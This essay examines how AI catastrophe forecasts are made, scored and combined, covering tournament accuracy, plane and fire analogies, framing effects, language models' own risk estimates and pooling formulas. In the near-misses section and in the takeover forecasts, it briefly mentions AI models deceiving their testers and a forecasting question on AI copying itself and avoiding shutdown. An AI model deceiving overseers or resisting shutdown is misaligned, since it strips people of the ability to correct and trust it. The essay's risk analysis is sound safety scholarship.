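By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The tournament's best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Members of the public scored far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

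Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three others about tests of language models, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

Each of the four results favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, the ratio between the two groups' probabilities for it. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be the right total only if the results were independent. All four happened because language models improved faster than expected, so together they may not favour the experts much more strongly than one does alone.

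The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among the superforecasters and $3.50 among the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

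The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for a link between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. With so few questions, the study could have missed a modest link. The next set of forecasts can be scored in 2030.

Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A good forecasting record therefore may not show that someone can predict a catastrophe, since the no-change rule would also have an excellent record until one happened.

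### Wrong about capability, wrong about danger?

Superforecasters have predicted AI progress poorly more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margin. They continued to do so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

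An estimate of danger combines the chance that people build very powerful AI with the chance of catastrophe if they do. A test score bears directly only on the first, so superforecasters who mispredicted AI's scores are not necessarily wrong about the danger. Both groups in the 2023 collaboration thought powerful AI about 90% likely by 2100. If all the risk comes from such AI, the sceptics' 0.12% implies a risk of 0.13% once it exists, and the worried group's 20% implies 23%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI is built, so even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would not resolve it.

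Faster AI progress increases the danger because it leaves less time to prepare. If the superforecasters of 2022 had assumed slow progress and now applied the fivefold increase that LEAP's experts expect from rapid progress, their 0.38% would become about 2%, a serious increase but still only a tenth of the worried group's figure. Many sceptics expect the world to change slowly, and use that expectation to judge both how soon AI will become powerful and how likely it is to kill people. Because it led to wrong forecasts on AI tests, it may also deserve less trust on AI danger, though it was right about hydrogen, which is a reason not to drop it altogether.

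Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions by 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their predictions were close on most tests of AI ability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected a best score of 40% and the result was 40.7%. They were worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

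That mixed record matters because a catastrophe would depend on both what AI can do and how governments and the public respond. Among the same 421 people, those who expected AI to match humans at every job by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

### What three quiet years prove

The researchers in the largest survey gave their estimates in autumn 2023, and about three years have passed without an AI catastrophe. If the risk is a constant *r* a year, the chance of *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For three years, that chance is 0.999³, or 99.7%, if the risk is 0.1% a year, and 0.95³, or 85.7%, if it is 5% a year. By Bayes' rule, three years without a catastrophe multiply the odds of the lower risk against the higher by 0.997/0.857, or about 1.16.

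Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 2023 should now give the lower one a probability of 54%. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 in its favor would take about 46 years without a catastrophe. For extinction, even this weak evidence is open to the objection that undermined the collider argument, because nobody would be around to observe an extinction if it had happened.

Years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence against someone who expects danger only once AI passes some later level of capability, because she was almost certain those years would be safe. The next few years may also settle little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 figures, LEAP's median expert put the risk of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If no such catastrophe happened by 2030, that would favour the lower figure by only 1.01 to 1.

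A few years without a catastrophe would count more against people who forecast a high risk soon. Paul Christiano gave a 50% chance of a takeover within three years. If companies go at full speed and nothing happens by the end of 2029, someone who thought the risk negligible will have given that outcome about twice the probability he did. For Marcus Williams, who reportedly gave 70% over the same length of time, the ratio would be 3.3 to 1. Both forecasts carry conditions, so three uneventful years under strict regulation would count against neither.

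How strongly a quiet year suggests that AI is safe therefore depends on how capable AI was that year, and capability has grown faster than forecasters expected. In spring 2026, LEAP's panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some panellists took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from general release as a sign that AI already had dangerous capabilities. If they are right, each quiet year from now on will be better evidence of safety than the last three were.

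### Near misses

Airlines learn about danger from near misses as well as crashes. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear of it. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents from air traffic controllers and pilots at every airline.

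Near misses can also improve an estimate of the crash rate, which is the rate of near misses multiplied by the number of crashes per near miss. If past records contain one crash for every 1,000 near misses and near misses then double, safety officials can expect crashes to double too, long before there are enough crashes to show it. This works because the ratio is known from past crashes, and because a near miss and a crash usually have the same causes and differ by a few seconds or metres.

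AI models misbehave often enough in tests for researchers to measure the rate, but much of the work in 2026 concerns failures too rare for ordinary testing. If a model does something harmful once in a million answers, a test of 10,000 answers has a 1% chance of catching it, while a billion answers in public use would produce about a thousand cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of a single rare output, and suggests using the results in an earlier method that forecasts how such risks grow from a small test to full use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) scores how close an AI agent comes to failure on each task, then forecasts its worst case in use from a small sample. It also describes how to train agents so that these forecasts become more accurate. An agent could become predictable by failing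 badly every time, so the training discourages gains in predictability achieved that way.

These methods could make the rate of small failures about as reliable as fire statistics. The share that would end in catastrophe remains unknown, and counting more small failures does not help to estimate it. Suppose people record 10,000 serious AI failures in a year and none is a catastrophe. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 such failures could be catastrophic, so another 10,000 next year could bring as many as three catastrophes. With 1,000 failures a year, the share could be as high as 3 in 1,000, and the limit for next year would again be three. The number of failures cancels out, so the limit depends only on the fact that one year passed without a catastrophe.

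The share may also change, because a model that deceives its testers today may be unable to do much harm, but a far more capable one with the same tendency might be able to. Extrapolating from small failures to large ones has the same problem that titotal found with terrorism, and with AI the system producing the failures also changes over time.

Misbehaviour can still be evidence about the mechanism, as the eroded seals were on the Shuttle. How much it should change anyone's estimate depends on who expected it. If an observed deception is twice as likely where AI is heading for catastrophe as where it isn't, the worried group's 20% becomes 33% and the sceptics' 0.12% becomes 0.24%. If both sides had expected today's models to deceive people sometimes, the deception is about equally likely in either case, and neither figure should change much. The same is true of much worse events. LEAP's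 median superforecaster gave a 70% chance to an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, slightly more than the median expert did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Because the two forecasts were so close, such a disaster would not show that the experts had been right to worry more about extinction.

A better test is one on which the two sides expect different results, such as the 2023 collaboration's question about whether AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. The sceptics would worry if AI gained these abilities by then. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried participants would be reassured if it did not, because AI would have progressed for years without the abilities they feared.

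People also respond to the failures they find. Some of LEAP's panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Two people could therefore accept the same list of failures from 2026, and one might raise their estimate because the failures show that AI is hard to control, while the other might lower theirs because developers caught the failures in time to fix them.

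## Do comparisons with planes and fires make AI estimates look more exact than they are?

Forecasting records and recent events cannot yet show whose estimate of AI catastrophe is right. Many people explain the estimates by comparing AI to a plane that might crash. The best-known version opened a New York Times essay in March 2023. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half of the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board. They then cited a 2022 survey in which, by their account, half of more than 700 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI. In *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, the newsletter writer BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) used the same comparison to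 explain Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, and added a second comparison to a bottle of water with a 10% chance of containing poison.

### From the plane to AI

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A sensible traveller would refuse a plane that experts give a 10% chance of crashing.
- Experts give AI about a 10% chance of wiping out humanity.
- Humanity should therefore refuse to go ahead with AI, or at least slow down.

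Few people would dispute the claim about the traveller. By IATA's five-year rate, an ordinary flight has about one chance in 5.6 million of a fatal accident, so a flight with a 10% chance would be 560,000 times as dangerous. A traveller who refuses it waits a few hours for the next flight.

The sentence about the plane makes the claim about AI experts sound much stronger than it is. Readers know that people measure the safety of flying, so when they then see the same "10%" applied to AI, they can easily assume that somebody has measured its danger too. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023), who answered the essay on Twitter the next day, called the comparison "wildly misleading". He wrote that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". Shendruk makes the same contrast and calls an estimate of AI doom "a hunch with a percent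 sign", which people believe because of the expert's reputation.

The 10% risk for the plane in the essay is a degree of belief rather than a measured accident rate, as are the estimates for AI. No airline has a fleet in which one flight in ten crashes, so if half of the engineers put the risk at 10%, they must be worried about something in this particular aircraft, as Thiokol's engineers were about the Shuttle's seals. A passenger takes their estimate seriously because aircraft engineers have good grounds for their beliefs, having tested the parts and studied earlier crashes. The conclusion carries over to AI only if the reader trusts AI researchers on extinction as much as engineers on wings, and Giansiracusa's objection is strong on this point.

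He also thinks that airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is risky, while AI experts benefit if people overestimate how powerful AI is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Evan Hubinger's warning of a risk above 10% as either a gaffe or fear marketing, weeks before his employer, Anthropic, was due to sell shares to the public. But the marketing explanation fits poorly with Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

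The survey result is also disputed. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* calls the claim about half of the researchers false. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, lead researcher Katja Grace explains that each participant saw a randomly chosen version of the extinction question, and that the versions had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. In 2022, the median was 10% on a version about people failing to control AI and 5% on a more general one. Harari and his co-authors therefore took a real figure from the most alarming version. The estimates didn't come only from enthusiasts, since in 2023 researchers who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

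An NBC interviewer asked Aza Raskin where he stood on the survey result. According to a transcript in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Video Link*, he answered "I don't know!" and went on to the plane comparison without giving an estimate of his own. This is consistent, because a passenger who knows nothing about engineering can still be right to listen to the engineers. But the whole argument then depends on how much the experts know.

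The comparison also depends on the period covered. A flight lasts hours, whereas the 2022 question had no deadline and many other estimates run to 2100. Spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, a 10% chance is 0.14% a year, or about one in 700, which is not far from the one in 987 yearly chance of a fire in an English home. The same credence can therefore sound like the risk of flying on a plane that nobody would board or like a slightly higher than usual risk of a house fire. The comparison with a house fire makes the danger seem too ordinary, because English homes have only about one death for every 142 fires and few people who worry about AI think the danger is the same every year.

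### One fault in every plane

Suppose 100 planes are about to take off. In one case, each has an independent 10% chance of crashing. In the other, all 100 came from the same factory, and we have 10% credence that the factory built in a fault that will make every one of them crash. The worn press and the possibly flawed one differ in the same way, but here many lives are at stake at once.

| | Each plane has its own 10% risk | 10% credence in a fault that all share |
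|---|---|---|
| Risk to a passenger taking one flight | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no plane crashes | About 1 in 38,000 | 90% |
| Chance that all 100 crash | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 10% |
| Risk on the next flight after one plane lands safely | 10% | 0 |
| Chance that two parents on separate planes both die | 1% | 10% |

If the planes share any fault, one test flight with no passengers would reveal it. Real aircraft are usually somewhere in between. Every Boeing 737 MAX had the same flawed software, but regulators grounded the fleet after two crashes. Airlines now try to find such faults sooner. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025) describes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which industry, labour and government bodies set up in 1997 to look for hazards in shared data before they caused accidents. Its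 members agreed early on that airlines would not compete on safety.

After a plane crash, people can learn from it by grounding the fleet and sharing data. Nobody could do this after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. Developers can still test weaker systems, where a failure would be survivable, but a safe test is reassuring only if a fault in the stronger system would also have shown up in the weaker one. Whether it would is one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

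Spreading the risk also stops working when the failures share a cause. Suppose each flight has a 10% chance of a fatal crash. If crashes are independent, parents who take separate planes raise the chance that at least one of them dies from 10% to 19%, but cut the chance that their children lose both parents from 10% to 1%. If both planes have the same fault and would crash together, the chance of losing both parents stays at 10%.

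At the English rate, a fire insurer that covers 10,000 homes can expect about ten fires a year, usually between four and sixteen, and can pay for them out of the premiums. Suppose instead that each year there is a one-in-987 chance that a shared wiring fault sets all 10,000 homes alight. The average is still about ten fires a year, so the premium needed to cover the average cost is the same, but the insurer would pay nothing in almost every year and go bankrupt in the year the fault occurred. People who call AI safety work "insurance" overlook this difference, and also that nobody could collect after an extinction, so smoke alarms and better wiring are a closer comparison.

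Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives an example of how easily people treat a shared risk as if it were a rate. His fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has founded an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, Gowers writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is correct as an average, since 0.1% of some 8.3 billion people is 8.3 million. But it means a one-in-1,000 chance that the institute's work saved everyone; otherwise, the work would make no difference to whether humanity survived. Within a few years, fire services' records would show the effect of a campaign that gave smoke alarms to millions of homes, but no record could show whether Tsimerman's institute had saved anybody.

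For a passenger who will fly only once, it makes no difference whether one plane in ten will crash or there is a 10% chance that a shared fault will crash them all. She has a 10% chance of dying in either case and should refuse to board. Humanity is more like this passenger than like the airline, because there is only one human civilisation and we cannot observe a survival rate across many. A 10% credence should therefore not be taken less seriously than a 10% rate merely because it concerns a single all-or-nothing event.

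### Two coins

A credence and a measured rate of the same size also differ in how much new evidence moves them. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and a second coin is bent and has never been tossed. A person who can't tell which way the bend favours should give 50% to heads for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss, by Laplace's rule, is 50.05% for the well-tested coin (5,011/10,012) and 92% for the bent one (11/12). Philosophers call a credence *resilient* if new evidence would move it little, so the 50% for the well-tested coin is far more resilient than the 50% for the bent one.

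A 10% risk of crashing can rest on a lot of evidence or very little. If it comes from 1,000 crashes in 10,000 flights, another crash raises it to 10.01%. If it is an engineer's estimate, held only as firmly as if she had seen one crash in ten flights, another crash raises it to 18%. This difference doesn't matter to someone who must board now or never, but it should matter a great deal to someone who can wait, because a few more tests could change the engineer's estimate enough to change the decision, while the estimate based on the flight record will be much the same next year.

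An estimate can stay the same because a lot of evidence supports it, which makes it resilient, or because no new evidence arrives. The two camps in the 2023 collaboration barely changed their estimates in eight weeks, but that may only mean they had heard most of the arguments before.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander uses a similar example in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* to argue that a probability doesn't need to convey how much its holder knows. He gives 50% to heads for a fair coin, for a coin biased towards an unknown side, and for an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. In his view, 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask. He compares this to correctly answering "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism and to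 whether drinking monkey blood does, although scientists have studied only the vaccines.

That seems right as an account of what a probability means. But readers already know how thoroughly people have studied aeroplanes, so the plane comparison gives them no reason to ask the same about AI, where the question is still open.

### One in 50 or one in 30 million

A person's probability estimate should not change just because the answer is written in a different format. In 2022, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss, the one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and the one-in-10-million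 chance that a newborn will become president of the United States. They then gave their estimates by filling in the blank in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The typical graduate's estimate for AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, though nobody had learned anything about AI. No sane passenger would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing, but a plane with a one in 30 million chance would be about five times as safe as an ordinary flight. Believing a particular probability commits a person to some precautions and not to others. Since these two estimates would justify very different precautions, it is hard to maintain that the typical graduate believed any particular probability.

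Neither answer clearly reflects what people believed. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may type 1% or 2% because percentages below 1 look strange, and the same person may give odds of one in millions after reading examples about lightning and presidents. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which mattered more. One reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post introducing the results, suggested repeating the test with odds but using everyday examples, such as the roll of a die. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes its own earlier survey of Americans, which asked about extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common was about 1%.

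The odds format may sway experts less. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect far smaller than 600,000-fold could still matter. If the odds format lowered the AI experts' median of 3% by a factor of only 1,000, the median would be about one in 33,000. The steady medians in AI Impacts' survey do not show whether the format sways experts, because the survey's versions varied the description of the disaster and the deadline but not the scale on which researchers answered.

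The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants in the tournament who gave higher probabilities to disasters from AI also tended to give higher ones to disasters from engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This is another sign that people's habits with numbers affect their estimates, since some people may say 5% where others, about equally worried, say 0.5%. But the participants who gave higher probabilities may also have had good reasons to think the world is fragile in general.

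### 241 language models agree

Anyone who asks a chatbot how likely AI is to destroy humanity will probably get a figure near 10%. In November 2026, Kauk put the question from the 2023 researcher survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the human researchers gave answers between 0 and 70%, and the standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large as that of the models'.

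Like deaths in a single air crash, these 241 judgements are not independent. The models learned from much of the same human writing, including news of expert polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If the judgements were independent, the square-root rule would place their average within about 0.6 percentage points of 10.2%, and the risk of AI catastrophe would seem better known than the risk of a fatal plane crash. Kauk thinks the 10% probably reflects an average of what people have written, which developers then shaped by training the models to behave well. He warns that chatbots may give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans.

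Agreement among the models is also growing. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. Shared training data or exposure to one another's published answers could explain that too. Nearly half of the variation among single answers came from asking the same model the same question again.

Two of the results are harder to explain as averaging alone. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, and price is a rough guide to ability. Letting models reason for as long as possible hardly changed their best guess, but it raised the upper end of their stated range by 2.7 points. Kauk leaves open whether more capable models have some insight into what they could do. Until someone tests models trained without any published estimates, the simpler explanation is that models repeat human estimates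 from their training data, and a reader who has already seen the human surveys should hardly change their own estimate because of the models' 10%.

### Do the estimates have any basis?

AI risk estimates can shift with the format of the question, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that they also lack a sound basis. They recognise three ways a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic of a probability. She can reason inductively from past cases, as a car insurer does, reason deductively from a reliable model of how the world works, or offer her own judgement.

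Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be estimated by induction, because there are no comparable past cases. Their example of pure deduction is Sherlock Holmes, who says he has exactly a two-in-three chance of catching a suspect. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the only thing he doesn't know is which bust contains it. For AI, the nearest attempts use guesses about the brain's computing power to estimate how much human-level AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor find those guesses far shakier than anything in asteroid science, and they add that such a model would not address whether people would lose control of AI.

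That leaves judgement, which they do not accept as a separate kind of evidence. An expert's intuition has to come from past cases or from theory, whether or not she can explain it. If she has neither, calling her estimate a subjective probability only lets her avoid showing how she reached it.

Alexander's essay is often treated as the answer to this, although he was arguing mainly with people who think one-off events can't have probabilities. He points out that the words everybody uses, such as "unlikely", hide large differences. People are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050, and also very unlikely to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but the second is much less likely. Percentages make finer distinctions than these words do. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman gives an example of how the vaguer words can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff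 privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". The writer meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase to mean that the odds were favourable.

Alexander concedes that estimates about AI are "more lightly held" than those about politics or Mars. He still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion, and that people know something about the risk. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason for a low number, but AI seems more likely to do so than a minor invention such as a new way of cracking walnuts.

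Parts of his case do not carry over to AI extinction. He cites findings that superforecasters are more accurate when they give precise estimates, such as 23% instead of 20%. Those findings come from questions with known outcomes, and no such question resembles AI extinction. He also says that someone who knew nothing about the danger should give it 50%. Grossi's objection to the survival stories applies here too, because someone who divided the possibilities into four instead of two would have as good a reason to say 25%.

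Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, but object to basing policy on the current estimates for AI catastrophe. An adviser who tells Kennedy 30% gives him more information than one who says "a fair chance", but Kennedy would also want to know how the adviser reached that number before ordering a landing. A government that restricts what people may build owes them the same explanation.

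The AI estimates still have some basis. The Shuttle's engineers reached a useful rough range from partial records and a partial understanding of the seals. The evidence about AI is much thinner, so the range is wider, but it still gives reason to worry more about AI than about a harmless activity like cracking walnuts.

A lack of basis would count against low estimates as well as high ones. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, one reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, and the reader would add that the policies should also help if the danger is great. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers first. That may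 be a fair rule for politics, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

### When is the plane a fair comparison?

Defenders of the plane comparison can answer much of this criticism by dropping the 10% figure. A traveller who refuses any flight with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of crashing would refuse at 10% or at 1%. The experts' estimate could be nearly 1,000 times too high, and she would still be right not to board. Even the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI, 0.38%, would make a flight about 21,000 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. On this reading, the argument needs only a risk above some threshold, and the imprecision of the estimates matters only if the true risk could be below it.

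These comparisons could make AI estimates look more exact to some people. David Thorstad's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, one in 5 million, is roughly equal to the risk of a fatal accident on an ordinary flight. He can agree that nobody should board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing and still deny that AI is that dangerous. The argument therefore doesn't persuade the people who most need persuading, because they reject its premise about AI.

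The risk at which a traveller would refuse to board a plane also can't serve as humanity's threshold for AI. She loses a few hours by refusing, while slowing AI down might delay new medicines by years, so the break-even probability (the probability of catastrophe above which a precaution does more good than harm) has to be worked out from the harms and benefits of AI itself. Her decision also has no effect on whether the plane is faulty, whereas an estimate for AI usually includes a guess about what people will do, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed. If a forecaster says 1% because she expects governments to impose strict controls, a minister who cites her 1% as a reason not to impose them has misused it.

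The plane comparison is still useful for correcting people who think 10% is a small chance. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They use her remark to show how differently people interpret the same number, and they doubt that numbers help convey how worried experts are. But asking about boarding a plane with a 15% chance of crashing would have cleared up the confusion.

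The plane comparison is also a fair way to question people about their own estimates. Someone who builds advanced AI, puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, and would never board a plane at those odds should be able to explain the difference. She might answer that advanced AI will be built anyway and that she is more careful than whoever would replace her. Whether or not she is right, the question doesn't require a measured risk, because it uses her own estimate.

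Comparisons with planes and fires are least defensible when used to say how many times more dangerous AI is. "AI is 560,000 times as dangerous as flying" combines an accident rate that is uncertain by a factor of about two with a probability of AI catastrophe on which informed people differ by a factor of thousands. The ratio looks exact, but it is as uncertain as that probability.

The most persuasive part of the original essay may be its argument about consent and regulation, which needs no probability. Airline passengers choose to fly, and aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator before their planes can carry them. Harari and colleagues complain that AI companies are racing to put all of humanity on the plane, including everyone who would have refused. They write that drug companies have to test new medicines before selling them, and that AI developers should not push powerful systems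 into billions of lives faster than societies can safely absorb them. Giansiracusa quoted that passage and added, "Amen to this!!", although he had dismissed the 10% as unscientific.

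## Can conflicting estimates be combined into one probability?

A minister deciding about AI may ask for a single probability of catastrophe, even though experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands. Combining several people's probabilities into one with a formula is called *pooling*. Several reasonable formulas give very different answers when opinions differ as widely as they do about AI.

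Suppose five people estimate the chance of the same AI catastrophe by the same date as 0.0001% (one in a million), 0.4%, 3%, 25% and 95%. The arithmetic mean (the sum divided by five) is 24.7%, and the median (the middle answer) is 3%.

A third formula is the *geometric mean of odds*. Each probability *p* becomes odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.000001, 0.0040, 0.031, 0.33 and 19. Their product is about 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its fifth root gives odds of 0.0151, or a probability of 1.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.

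| Rule | All five | Without the most sceptical | Without the most alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24.7% | 30.9% | 7.1% |
| Median | 3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 14.3% | 0.25% |

The most alarmed member contributes 19 of the 24.7 percentage points in the arithmetic mean, which would still be 24% if the three lowest members had all answered zero. The geometric mean of odds depends heavily on how small the smallest answer is. If the most sceptical member had said one in a billion instead of one in a million, the result would have fallen from 1.5% to 0.4%, and an answer of zero would have made it zero whatever the other four thought. This is worrying because people whose answers shift by a factor of thousands with the format of the question probably can't tell whether they believe one in a million or one in a billion.

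### If one panellist is right

Suppose you are sure that exactly one panellist has the right probability, that the others' answers add nothing, and that you can't tell who is right even after hearing all five. You then have a 20% credence in each panellist's view, and the laws of probability require you to multiply each answer by 20% and add the results, which gives the arithmetic mean. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using this mean on these grounds.

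For example, suppose two inspectors examine a plane. One gives it a 50% chance of crashing, the other gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, and you think they are equally likely to be right. If you board, your chance of dying is about 25%, because there is an even chance that the first inspector is right. The geometric mean of the odds would understate the risk, at about one in 32,000.

The argument depends on weighting the estimates equally. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in 10, so the arithmetic mean is about one in 100, and buying a ticket looks like a bargain. Another commenter replies with a case where the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess from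 the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds that every variant of the Covid virus has it. The ten estimates could be identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only the estimates would give the same answer for both.

Choosing equal weights therefore expresses an opinion about AI, even if it looks neutral. Someone who gives the most alarmed panellist only a 2% chance of being right, and divides the rest equally among the other four, should arrive at a combined probability of 8.9% instead of the 24.7% that equal weights give.

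### If they are all reading the same evidence

Suppose instead that the evidence supports a probability of 1%, but Ann and Ben both misread it. Ann's odds are ten times too high, which gives her 9.2%, and Ben's are ten times too low, which gives him 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 4.6%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of exactly 1%, because the two errors cancel when the odds are multiplied.

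Ville Satopää and colleagues compared the rules in 2014 on 69 questions about world politics, answered by about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that the geometric mean of odds and the median both beat the arithmetic mean on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One commenter simulated forecasters who check on the same unfolding event at different times. Those who check later know more and tend to give more extreme answers, so a rule that gives extreme answers more influence does better.

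This is good evidence for ordinary forecasting but weaker evidence for AI catastrophe, because nobody can check whether the panellist who says one in a million knows more than the others or is overconfident.

A different rule applies if each person has separate evidence. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right and an equally good colleague is 96% confident. Any average would lower the doctor's confidence, but the colleague's agreement should raise it. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) recommend geometric pooling when everyone has the same information and multiplication when each person's information is private. To multiply, one finds the factor by which each person's evidence changed their odds from a shared starting point, then multiplies the starting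 odds by all of those factors.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If our five panellists all began at 1% and then each learned something different, their combined evidence supports 7%. If they all began at 10%, it supports about one in 194,000, because a higher starting probability makes their high answers weaker evidence of danger and their low answers stronger evidence of safety. Few AI experts could say what probability they started from, and since most of them have read the same papers, multiplying would count much of the evidence several times.

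Even with separate evidence, multiplication isn't always necessary. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* gives an example in which two people toss the same coin 100 times each. One gets 70 heads and the other 30, and each assigns a probability to every possible bias of the coin. The arithmetic mean of those probabilities has two peaks, near 30% and 70%, although the 200 tosses together suggest that the coin is fair. Geometric pooling correctly gives a single peak at 50%, but the peak is as wide as if there had been only 100 tosses, so it understates the strength of the evidence.

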